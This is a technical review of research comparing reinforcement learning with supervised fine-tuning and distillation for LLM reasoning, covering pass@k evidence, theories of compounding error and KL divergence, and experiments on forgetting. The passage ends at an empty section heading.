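*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

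They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, one problem became solvable after RL and four stopped being solvable.

To see how this develops during training, they ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

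| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, new problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Even on its training problems, the RL model's pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell, while its pass@1 more than quadrupled. But the paper's claim that base models consistently overtake RL models is too strong. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on new Omni-MATH problems.

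The base models also had no worked examples in their prompts, and Yue and colleagues say these models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses. Some of RL's advantage on the first attempt probably comes from answering in the expected form, which a base model can also do given enough attempts.

Lambert, quoted by the news site The Decoder, objects that the models trained only on MATH and GSM8K. He calls these datasets "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training" and says that scaling up RL requires broader data. Yang Yue, who led the study, replied that it focused on models trained with RL directly after pretraining. The objection applies to most of the mathematics models, but the study also included DAPO-32B, a strong RL model from another project, and its base model still overtook it on AIME 2024. Lambert's point about scale still holds because none of these models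 has more than 32 billion parameters.

### Lucky guesses and faulty checks

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would guess the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Base models may benefit more from luck because their wrong answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model produced one for 5 of 6 (excluding an ambiguous case) and the RL model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains only a minority of the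 successes. The programming results also suggest this, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

Checkers also mark some correct answers wrong. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) describes seven ways common checkers misread mathematics answers. For example, if a response first boxes 20 and then corrects it to 25, a checker that reads only the first box marks it wrong. This error would hide the self-correction that reasoning training is supposed to produce.

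### Why RL leaves the hardest problems behind

Kim and colleagues looked at which problems a model solves more often after RL. On MATH500, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 60.6 to 74.2 percent, while pass@256 barely changed, from 97.2 to 97.0 percent. Of the 78 problems that the base model solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, the RL model solved 65 in more than half of its attempts. Of the 18 problems that the base model solved only one to four times, 11 stayed in that range and 3 dropped to zero.

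They attribute this to GRPO getting no training signal from a group in which every attempt is wrong. If the model solves a hard problem twice in 256 attempts, 94 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no correct solution. The update then comes from easier problems, and may make the rare correct solution to the hard problem even less likely.

The model clearly improved little on the hardest problems, but the results are weak evidence that RL made it worse at them. A problem solved once in 256 attempts has a 37 percent chance of going unsolved in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. If the 18 problems were split evenly among one, two, three and four successes, chance alone would leave two or three of them unsolved in the next 256 attempts.

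*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) provides better evidence (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards). In a test with 3,000 prompts and several random seeds, models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the base model solved only rarely. Training that kept the model close to the base model on those prompts preserved the rare solutions, so RL can avoid at least some of this loss.

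RL also did more than make the base model's usual correct solutions more common. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on its own correct responses, accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. Fine-tuning it on the RL model's correct responses raised accuracy to 74.2 percent, close to the RL model's 74.8 percent. They conclude that RL produced good responses that the base model's output did not contain. Yue and colleagues conclude the opposite because the base model gave fairly high probability to the RL model's responses, but they checked only two problems. The two results are compatible if the better responses were possible but rare before RL.

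### Longer and harder RL

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve if training runs long enough. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it using a version of GRPO with changes meant to keep it exploring. One change was to periodically reset the reference copy that the KL penalty keeps the model close to.

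In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested two ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The later model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The net loss is probably real, because chance should produce similar numbers of gains and losses. It is also fairly small, since the later model still solved 93 percent of the questions the starting model had solved.

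The effect of ProRL varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but the models with and without ProRL both reached 100 percent when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model scored higher at every number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, it scored 28 percent on the first attempt, compared with 4 percent for the model without ProRL, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent, compared with 40.

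Wu and colleagues also report that the starting model solved 93.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts each, compared with 83.3 percent for ProRL. This result is less convincing because the difference is only three problems, and a model that guessed at random in a tenth of its responses would get 56 percent of the problems right by luck.

*MATH-Beyond* tests for new abilities more directly, with 181 problems that base models failed in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that no tested base model solved. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that ProRL's model did poorly even with 1,024 attempts.

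The strongest result in favor of RL comes from a different kind of task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned this task first through SFT and then through RL. The RL model solved 88.2 percent of the problems within 8 attempts and 96.3 percent within 256, while the SFT model reached only 85.7 percent within 256. RL added 33 solved problems and lost only one. Losing so few is very different from ProRL's result. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 points at 256, so more attempts might close some of it.

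One possible reason is that the models had much more to learn about formal specifications than about school mathematics. *ProRL* reportedly found the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. Yuan and colleagues used RL to teach a model to nest string functions in new ways, and those functions were also unfamiliar to the model before training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models learn through RL from problems they can't yet solve. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed for each problem, then chose 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it usually failed to solve in 256. They gave the model a short round of SFT on a teacher's traces for these problems before starting RL. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters,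 average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the gain depended on the teacher's traces, it doesn't show that RL alone can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the traces covered only 20 problems per round.

### What distillation adds

Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unlike the RL-trained models, stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that distillation can give a student model new ways of reasoning, but that RL in its current form can't.

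Kim and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the teacher's way of reasoning or from new knowledge. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept only training questions that the model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct traces per question from QwQ-32B. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, just as it did with RL. The fine-tuned model never solved 7 of the 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times, which is more than chance would easily explain.

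The 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI distilled from the same base model could solve more problems than the base model. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the base model, a difference of four problems. The base model's score was still 56.7 percent with 512 attempts per problem.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens capability only when it adds new knowledge, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge. DeepSeek-AI's model learned from about 800,000 responses, while Kim and colleagues' model learned from at most 30,000, all on questions it could already solve. The larger dataset probably also had harder questions and more varied methods. A fairer test would keep the teacher and number of traces the same and vary only whether the student could already solve the questions.

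Wu and colleagues compared SFT and RL more evenly, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. With 256 attempts, SFT solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8 percent of problems on the first attempt and SFT solved 36.0 percent, but with 256 attempts DAPO solved 55.2 percent and SFT solved 66.9 percent. SFT still had an advantage because it trained on written solutions, which RL did not use.

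*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) counted different solutions instead of solved problems. It sampled 256 responses per problem from published models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and treated responses with heavily overlapping text as the same solution. RL reduced the number of different correct solutions as well as wrong ones. SFT added correct solutions and kept many of the wrong ones. At the level of single sentences, RL concentrated the reasoning on a few recurring steps, while SFT spread it over many.

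The narrowing after RL is convincing because the RL model gave more correct responses, but those responses fell into fewer groups. The widening after SFT is harder to interpret. The number of groups could rise simply because there are more correct responses, and the method can count two wordings of the same argument as two solutions. The published models also differed in their training data.

### New abilities and transfer

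A model that can solve more mathematics problems won't necessarily do better in other subjects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, SFT greatly improved Qwen's competition mathematics but made it much worse at following instructions. Conversely, RL might make a model more reliable in subjects it didn't train on without enabling it to solve any new problems. This could explain RL's gains outside mathematics in Huan and colleagues' experiment, because their scores don't show whether the base model would have found the same answers with more attempts.

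Pass@k can't show whether a model has gained new abilities on many of the usual transfer tests, because they are multiple choice. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99 percent of the time. Researchers would need to use free-response questions or grade the reasoning as well as the answer.

A high pass@k is also useful only if you can tell which attempt is right, and an unfamiliar subject may have no automatic checker. One alternative is to take the most common answer. When Kim and colleagues did this with 256 attempts on MATH500, the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.8 percent and its base model scored 72.0 percent, although the two could solve almost the same share of problems.

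## Why might learning from one's own attempts generalize better?

RL trains a model on its own responses, while distillation trains it on a teacher's. There are several theories about why this difference should matter, and they make different predictions. One is about mistakes that build up over a long response, two are about how training changes what the model could already do, and another is about how much easier it can be to check an answer than to produce one.

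### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A distilled student learns to continue prefixes its teacher wrote, but at inference it has to continue its own. Suppose it picks a wrong token 0.1 percent of the time when the prefix is the teacher's. The chance that it picks no wrong tokens in a 2,000-token trace is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 13.5 percent. In the other 86.5 percent of traces, the student ends up with a prefix its teacher didn't write, and its error rate could be much higher after that.

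Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly such errors can compound when a program learns to play a video game by imitating an expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert reaches, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

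$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because a longer task has more steps where a mistake can happen and more steps that each mistake can affect. In the example, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 4,000, which is more than the largest total penalty possible over 2,000 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Errors do accumulate this badly on some problems. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for one where the student copies its last output, so one copying error makes every later answer wrong until another reverses it. With the numbers above, the formula gives about 755 mistakes instead of two.

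The bound is much better if $\varepsilon$ measures mistakes in situations that the student itself reaches:

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u=5$, the student's extra cost in the example would be at most 10. If the expert could not recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

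Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to lower the error rate in situations the student itself reaches. The student acts, the expert labels each situation with the right action, and the student retrains on all the labels collected so far. The closest equivalent for language models is on-policy distillation. Outcome RL also uses the student's own prefixes, but no expert shows the student what it should have written next, so the bound doesn't apply directly. Outcome RL can teach recovery only if the model sometimes recovers by chance.

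### When longer traces are not a problem

A language model can't delete a token it has written, so Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the value of RL unless the model can backtrack. Reasoning models can backtrack, but their teachers' long traces also contain corrected mistakes, so SFT on those traces gives the student some of the practice that the compounding-error argument says it lacks. In Wei and Kim's graph, training on traces that included dead ends eliminated the exponential penalty of imitation. The compounding-error argument is strongest when the training solutions contain no corrected mistakes, and when the student's mistakes are unlike the teacher's.

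Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the argument more directly. They analyze imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the student is able to represent the teacher exactly. After training on $n$ traces, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about

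$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could learn. If a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then $R=1$ and the length of the trace doesn't appear at all.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which assumes that the error per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of traces. In their setting, the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a trace depends on how many traces it has seen, not on their length, so its error per token must fall as traces get longer. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow with length. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

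The assumption that the student can represent the teacher may fail when a small model learns from a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that in this case, with any next-token-style objective, the student's error can exceed that of the best available student by a factor that grows at least linearly with sequence length.

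Compounding error therefore predicts that SFT will do worst with small students, long responses and traces that contain no corrections. Ren and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since their smallest model learned to write long traces but kept failing to finish them. Huan and colleagues' results fit less well. Their SFT model nearly matched RL on competition mathematics, where its traces were long, and fell furthest behind on tests that need only short answers. The SFT model might make more mistakes in unfamiliar subjects, but the RL model was also trained only on mathematics, so its own prefixes in other subjects were new to it too.

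### The nearest solution that works

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that RL favors whichever successful behavior is closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, and only B and C give the right answer. Training has to move probability away from A, but it can divide that probability between B and C in any proportion.

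Let $p$ be the starting model, $S$ the set of correct responses, and $q$ any model that gives only correct responses. For a response in $S$, $p(y)=p(S)\,p(y\mid S)$, and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S)$$

The second term is the same for every successful model. The first is zero only if $q$ keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. The nearest successful model therefore keeps B three times as likely as C, and its distance from the starting model is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

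| Methods used after training | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 75% B, 25% C | 0.92 |
| B only | 1.20 |
| C only | 2.30 |

A student that imitates a teacher who uses only C ends up in the last row. RL starts from the model's own samples. If it discards the failures, B and C remain in a three-to-one ratio, which is the nearest solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the nearest successful model, even without a KL penalty in the objective.

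The proof covers a single choice from a finite set of responses, with a reward of 0 or 1. It also assumes that the possible models form a mathematically convenient family, which neural networks generally don't, and that each round of training fits the successful samples almost perfectly. Real RL takes small gradient steps, which changes the result even in the example. If the model has one adjustable score per method and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, the first step raises B's score three times as much as C's, because B comes up three times as often. B then pulls further ahead, and the model drifts towards using only B, the middle row of the table. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that RL keeps reducing the variety of a model's paths. Even so, a model that uses only B is much closer to the starting model than one that uses only C.

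This theory predicts that the choice of training text matters more than the choice of algorithm. SFT on responses from a teacher that happened to use B and C in a three-to-one ratio would move the model no further than the ideal form of RL. It also predicts no difference between the methods when only one response is correct. If only C were correct, any successful model would have to move 2.30 nats.

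The theorem measures the divergence with the trained model first, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting in their experiments was best predicted by the divergence with the starting model first, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. This second divergence is infinite for every row of the table, because method A has gone from 60 percent to zero. If each abandoned method keeps 1 percent, it is 2.09 for the mixture of B and C and 3.25 for C alone. In this example, the mixture has the smaller divergence in both directions, but the theorem doesn't prove that minimizing one divergence minimizes the other.

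### Why seeking one peak can preserve another

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also explain forgetting with KL divergence, but they measure the distance to a target and not to the starting model. If $\pi^*$ is the target, SFT on samples from it minimizes the "forward" divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ minimizes the "reverse" divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where the target is a reweighted version of the starting model:

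$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the target in the earlier example is 17 percent A, 62 percent B and 21 percent C. The ratio of B to C stays at three to one, so the penalty counteracts the drift towards B.

Forward and reverse KL penalize different errors. Suppose the target splits evenly between two answers and the model gives only one of them. The forward divergence is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to the other answer, while the reverse divergence is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Minimizing forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover every peak of the target, whereas minimizing reverse KL allows it to settle on one. Chen and colleagues found that RL preserved old abilities better than SFT in language models, which is the opposite of what this difference suggests.

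One possible explanation comes from a simulation on a number line. The target distribution has a large peak at −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, representing the new task. Training continued until the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (complete overlap is 1). Forgetting was then measured as the amount of overlap with the old peak that the model had lost.

When the model was a single bell curve starting near the old peak, it lost less with forward KL (0.64) than with reverse KL (0.70), as usually expected. It forgot a great deal with both methods because a single curve can reach the new peak only by stretching or by moving away from the old one.

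The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5, partway to the new task. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. The samples for forward KL all came from the new peak, so training moved probability away from the model's old peak to cover them. The samples for reverse KL came from the model itself. Those from its old peak already matched the target and needed little correction, so training mostly moved the smaller peak.

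Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the second case because it already has many separate abilities. That seems reasonable, but some of RL's advantage comes from how the simulation is set up. The paper describes the reverse-KL target in one place as the new peak and in another as both peaks. Only the second description fits the result, since a target without the old peak would have pulled the model away from that peak. RL's target therefore included the old knowledge, which was missing from the SFT samples. This is a fair picture of SFT on one narrow task, but it means the two runs differ in more than the direction of the KL divergence.

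The learning rate also mattered, since forward KL learned the new peak only at a rate 15 times as high as the one for reverse KL. RL also stopped protecting old abilities when the new task was further away. The theory therefore predicts that RL will preserve old abilities more reliably when the model can already partly do the new task than when the task is very unfamiliar.

### From retention to transfer

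The nearest-solution and two-peak theories are about forgetting. They can account for much of the gap between SFT and RL in Chu's and Huan's experiments, because much of that gap came from performance declines after SFT. They don't explain why RL on mathematics would make a model better at science, or why RL on New York routes would help it navigate other cities.

Explaining transfer requires assuming that a small change learned on one task is also useful on others. This could happen if the model already uses its favored methods in many subjects. For example, strengthening its habit of checking units in physics-like mathematics problems might help it in chemistry, while a teacher's specialized trick would not. Neither theory proves that this happens or explains how training on one task affects responses to unrelated prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism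 to explain why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities.

Staying close to the starting model can also be a disadvantage. If a new subject requires a technique the starting model almost never uses, training that favors its usual solutions won't make that technique more likely. This would fit the finding that distillation from a strong teacher often lets a model solve more new problems than RL does.

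### When checking is easier than solving

In preference tuning, people choose the better of two responses, and developers can train a model directly on these choices. Many developers instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices, and then use it to score the first model's own responses. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling because the reward model adds no information about people's preferences beyond the choices it was trained on. They prove that under ideal conditions, with equally expressive models, both methods produce the same result.

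One experiment compared two ways of training models to summarize posts with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The first version trained on the original pairs. The second sampled 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The second version won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o, although both used the same human data, optimizer and form of regularization. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied.

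One explanation is that a good checker can be much simpler than a good solver. In a maze of 100 cells with known walls and an unknown goal, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, possible policies that pick one of four directions in each cell. But there are only 100 possible goals, and a planner can work out a route to each. A learner that first identifies the goal and then plans has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that learns a direction for every cell from examples.

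In their notation, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ is the set of simple reward functions and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. Direct training searches all policies, while learning a simple reward and then running RL searches only $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. They prove that learning a reward and then running RL finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the data, provided that the model can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward and that the rewards meet a corresponding technical condition.

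This gives the model's own samples a more modest role, as a practical way to find a policy that satisfies the checker. Without scores, they contribute nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model generated its own summaries also barely improved the results.

The theory predicts that RL's advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as solving. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, summaries were only two words long, and training on the model's own samples improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. Shorter responses also leave less room for errors to compound, so either theory could explain this result. In the second test, the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary. Checking was then as hard as solving, because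 a checker that contained that summary could produce the best answer by copying it. Training on the model's own samples brought no improvement, even though the summaries were of normal length. This is better evidence for the theory, but a reward model without access to the human summary may estimate overlap poorly, which could also explain the result.

Outcome RL for mathematics seems to fit the theory well, since comparing a final answer with the correct one is far easier than solving the problem. The checker also adds information, because it has the right answers. But the evidence for the theory comes from summarization with small models, and the theory mainly explains why RL would learn a task better from limited data. It doesn't predict which policy the model will learn when several satisfy the checker. In the card game, a model that reads the king's value from the prompt and one that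 always counts it as 10 earn the same reward throughout training, but only the first can adapt when the rule changes.

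## What do experiments say about the model's own samples as the cause?

The nearest-solution and two-peak theories both imply that a model forgets less when it trains on text it wrote itself. Experiments mostly support this for instruction-tuned models, but the reason is less clear. In the most tightly controlled comparison, the same teacher model scored both the student's text and its own, and the student forgot about as much whichever text it trained on. Few of the experiments test whether a new skill carries over to other tasks, and those that do have mixed results.

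### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model turns a user's request into the right call to a program. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used the same prompts with correct responses, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

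With either method, a model forgets more when it is trained harder, so comparing one run of each can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new skill and keeping the old abilities. For the language models, the highest learning rate they tried with SFT was less than twice the highest they tried with RL, a much smaller difference than in Huan's experiment.

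As the new skill improved, the old scores stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new problems came with a large loss elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that a given gain in chemistry came with about the same loss of old abilities at all three sizes.

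A lower benchmark score may only mean that the model now presents its answers differently. To check for deeper changes, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. They measured whether paragraphs that produced similar activity before training still did so afterward, with a score near 1 meaning little change. The RL model scored 0.94, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the form of the answers, although the measure can't show which abilities the change harmed.

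Finding the cause required many more runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers built a toy task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network receives a picture of a digit and can answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They trained the network on this task and on pictures of clothing, then continued with the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

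Across about 500 trained networks and checkpoints per method, forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits. The same curve fitted both RL and SFT, with an R² (the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for) of 0.96. Measures of how far the parameters had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements.

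They also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of a model's parameters. In their runs, RL changed so few parameters because the number format used for training, bfloat16, rounds away very small updates. With a more precise format, RL changed parameters throughout the model and performed just as well.

Longer training usually moves a model further from its starting point and makes it forget more, so the correlation alone doesn't show that distance causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a better test by changing the labels. For each picture, they worked out the correct labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, which meant keeping the correct digits in the proportions the network already gave them. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Hou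 and colleagues' student models similarly matched RL by copying an RL-trained model. Imitation can therefore preserve old abilities if the examples are close enough to what the model already does.

### Own samples or negative examples

RL trains on the model's own responses, and it also makes wrong responses less likely, which SFT never does. Either difference could explain why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

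| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

In 1–0 REINFORCE, the current model generates responses, and training gives the correct ones a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. SimPO trains the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response, both taken from outside sources.

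Negative examples do not seem to explain why RL forgets less than SFT. 1–0 REINFORCE, which trains on the model's own responses but leaves out the wrong ones, forgot about as little as GRPO, which includes them. SimPO adds wrong responses to training on outside text, and it forgot about as much as SFT. The two methods that used the model's own responses also reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

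This test covers one task and one model with 3 billion parameters. SimPO's loss compares pairs of responses, so it differs from SFT in more than the addition of wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues chose it because a more direct version was unstable. The comparison between 1–0 REINFORCE and SFT is cleaner, since both raise the probability of correct responses and differ mainly in where those responses come from.

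Chen and colleagues provide broader evidence in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, the knowledge test MMLU, or Countdown. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, keeping only the correct ones.

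To test whether GRPO's advantage formula mattered, they also ran REINFORCE with a plain reward of 1 or 0, which is nearly the same as 1–0 REINFORCE. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
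| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, which may by itself explain why it forgot less in those cases. It can't explain the last row, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lost 29 points. The advantage formula therefore seems to affect learning more than forgetting.

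Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO without its KL penalty, the most obvious thing keeping an RL model near its starting point. The trade-off between learning and forgetting barely changed, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. RL mostly retained old abilities even without the penalty.

Some of the SFT losses look like more than ordinary forgetting. On AlpacaEval, Llama 8B won 41.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 before training and none after SFT on Countdown. Qwen 7B fell from 36.5 percent to 0.4 percent. After SFT, both models were probably treating ordinary requests as number puzzles. After RL on Countdown, Llama won 42.0 percent and Qwen won 34.6 percent.

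### How recent the samples must be

Generating new text throughout training takes a lot of compute. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes less because the starting model generates all the responses in advance. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, trained on the correct ones for two passes, and found severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on the other tasks after training on its own responses to MMLU questions, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO.

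This result is hard to reconcile with the nearest-solution theory, in which keeping only the starting model's successes leads exactly to the nearest successful model. The discrepancy may arise because the theory assumes that training reproduces the whole distribution of successes. A real run uses at most five examples per question and repeats them, so the model can become far too confident in those particular wordings. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

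In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes a new set of responses at the start of each epoch. Chen and colleagues tested this with the two Qwen models on instruction following and MMLU, training until accuracy on the new task matched SFT's. The models forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO. Iterative-SFT uses the same loss as ordinary SFT, so this is good evidence that the data makes the difference. It also shows that the data can be somewhat out of date, since the responses are refreshed only once per epoch.

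Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27 percent of the variation. GRPO moved the models least and made them forget least on every task. But when SFT on the model's own responses was compared with SFT on the larger model's responses, the version that had moved further forgot less in four of six comparisons. They estimated each distance from only 100 examples, which adds noise. Still, distance seems to separate RL from SFT better than it ranks different kinds of SFT.

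### A disagreement about the cause

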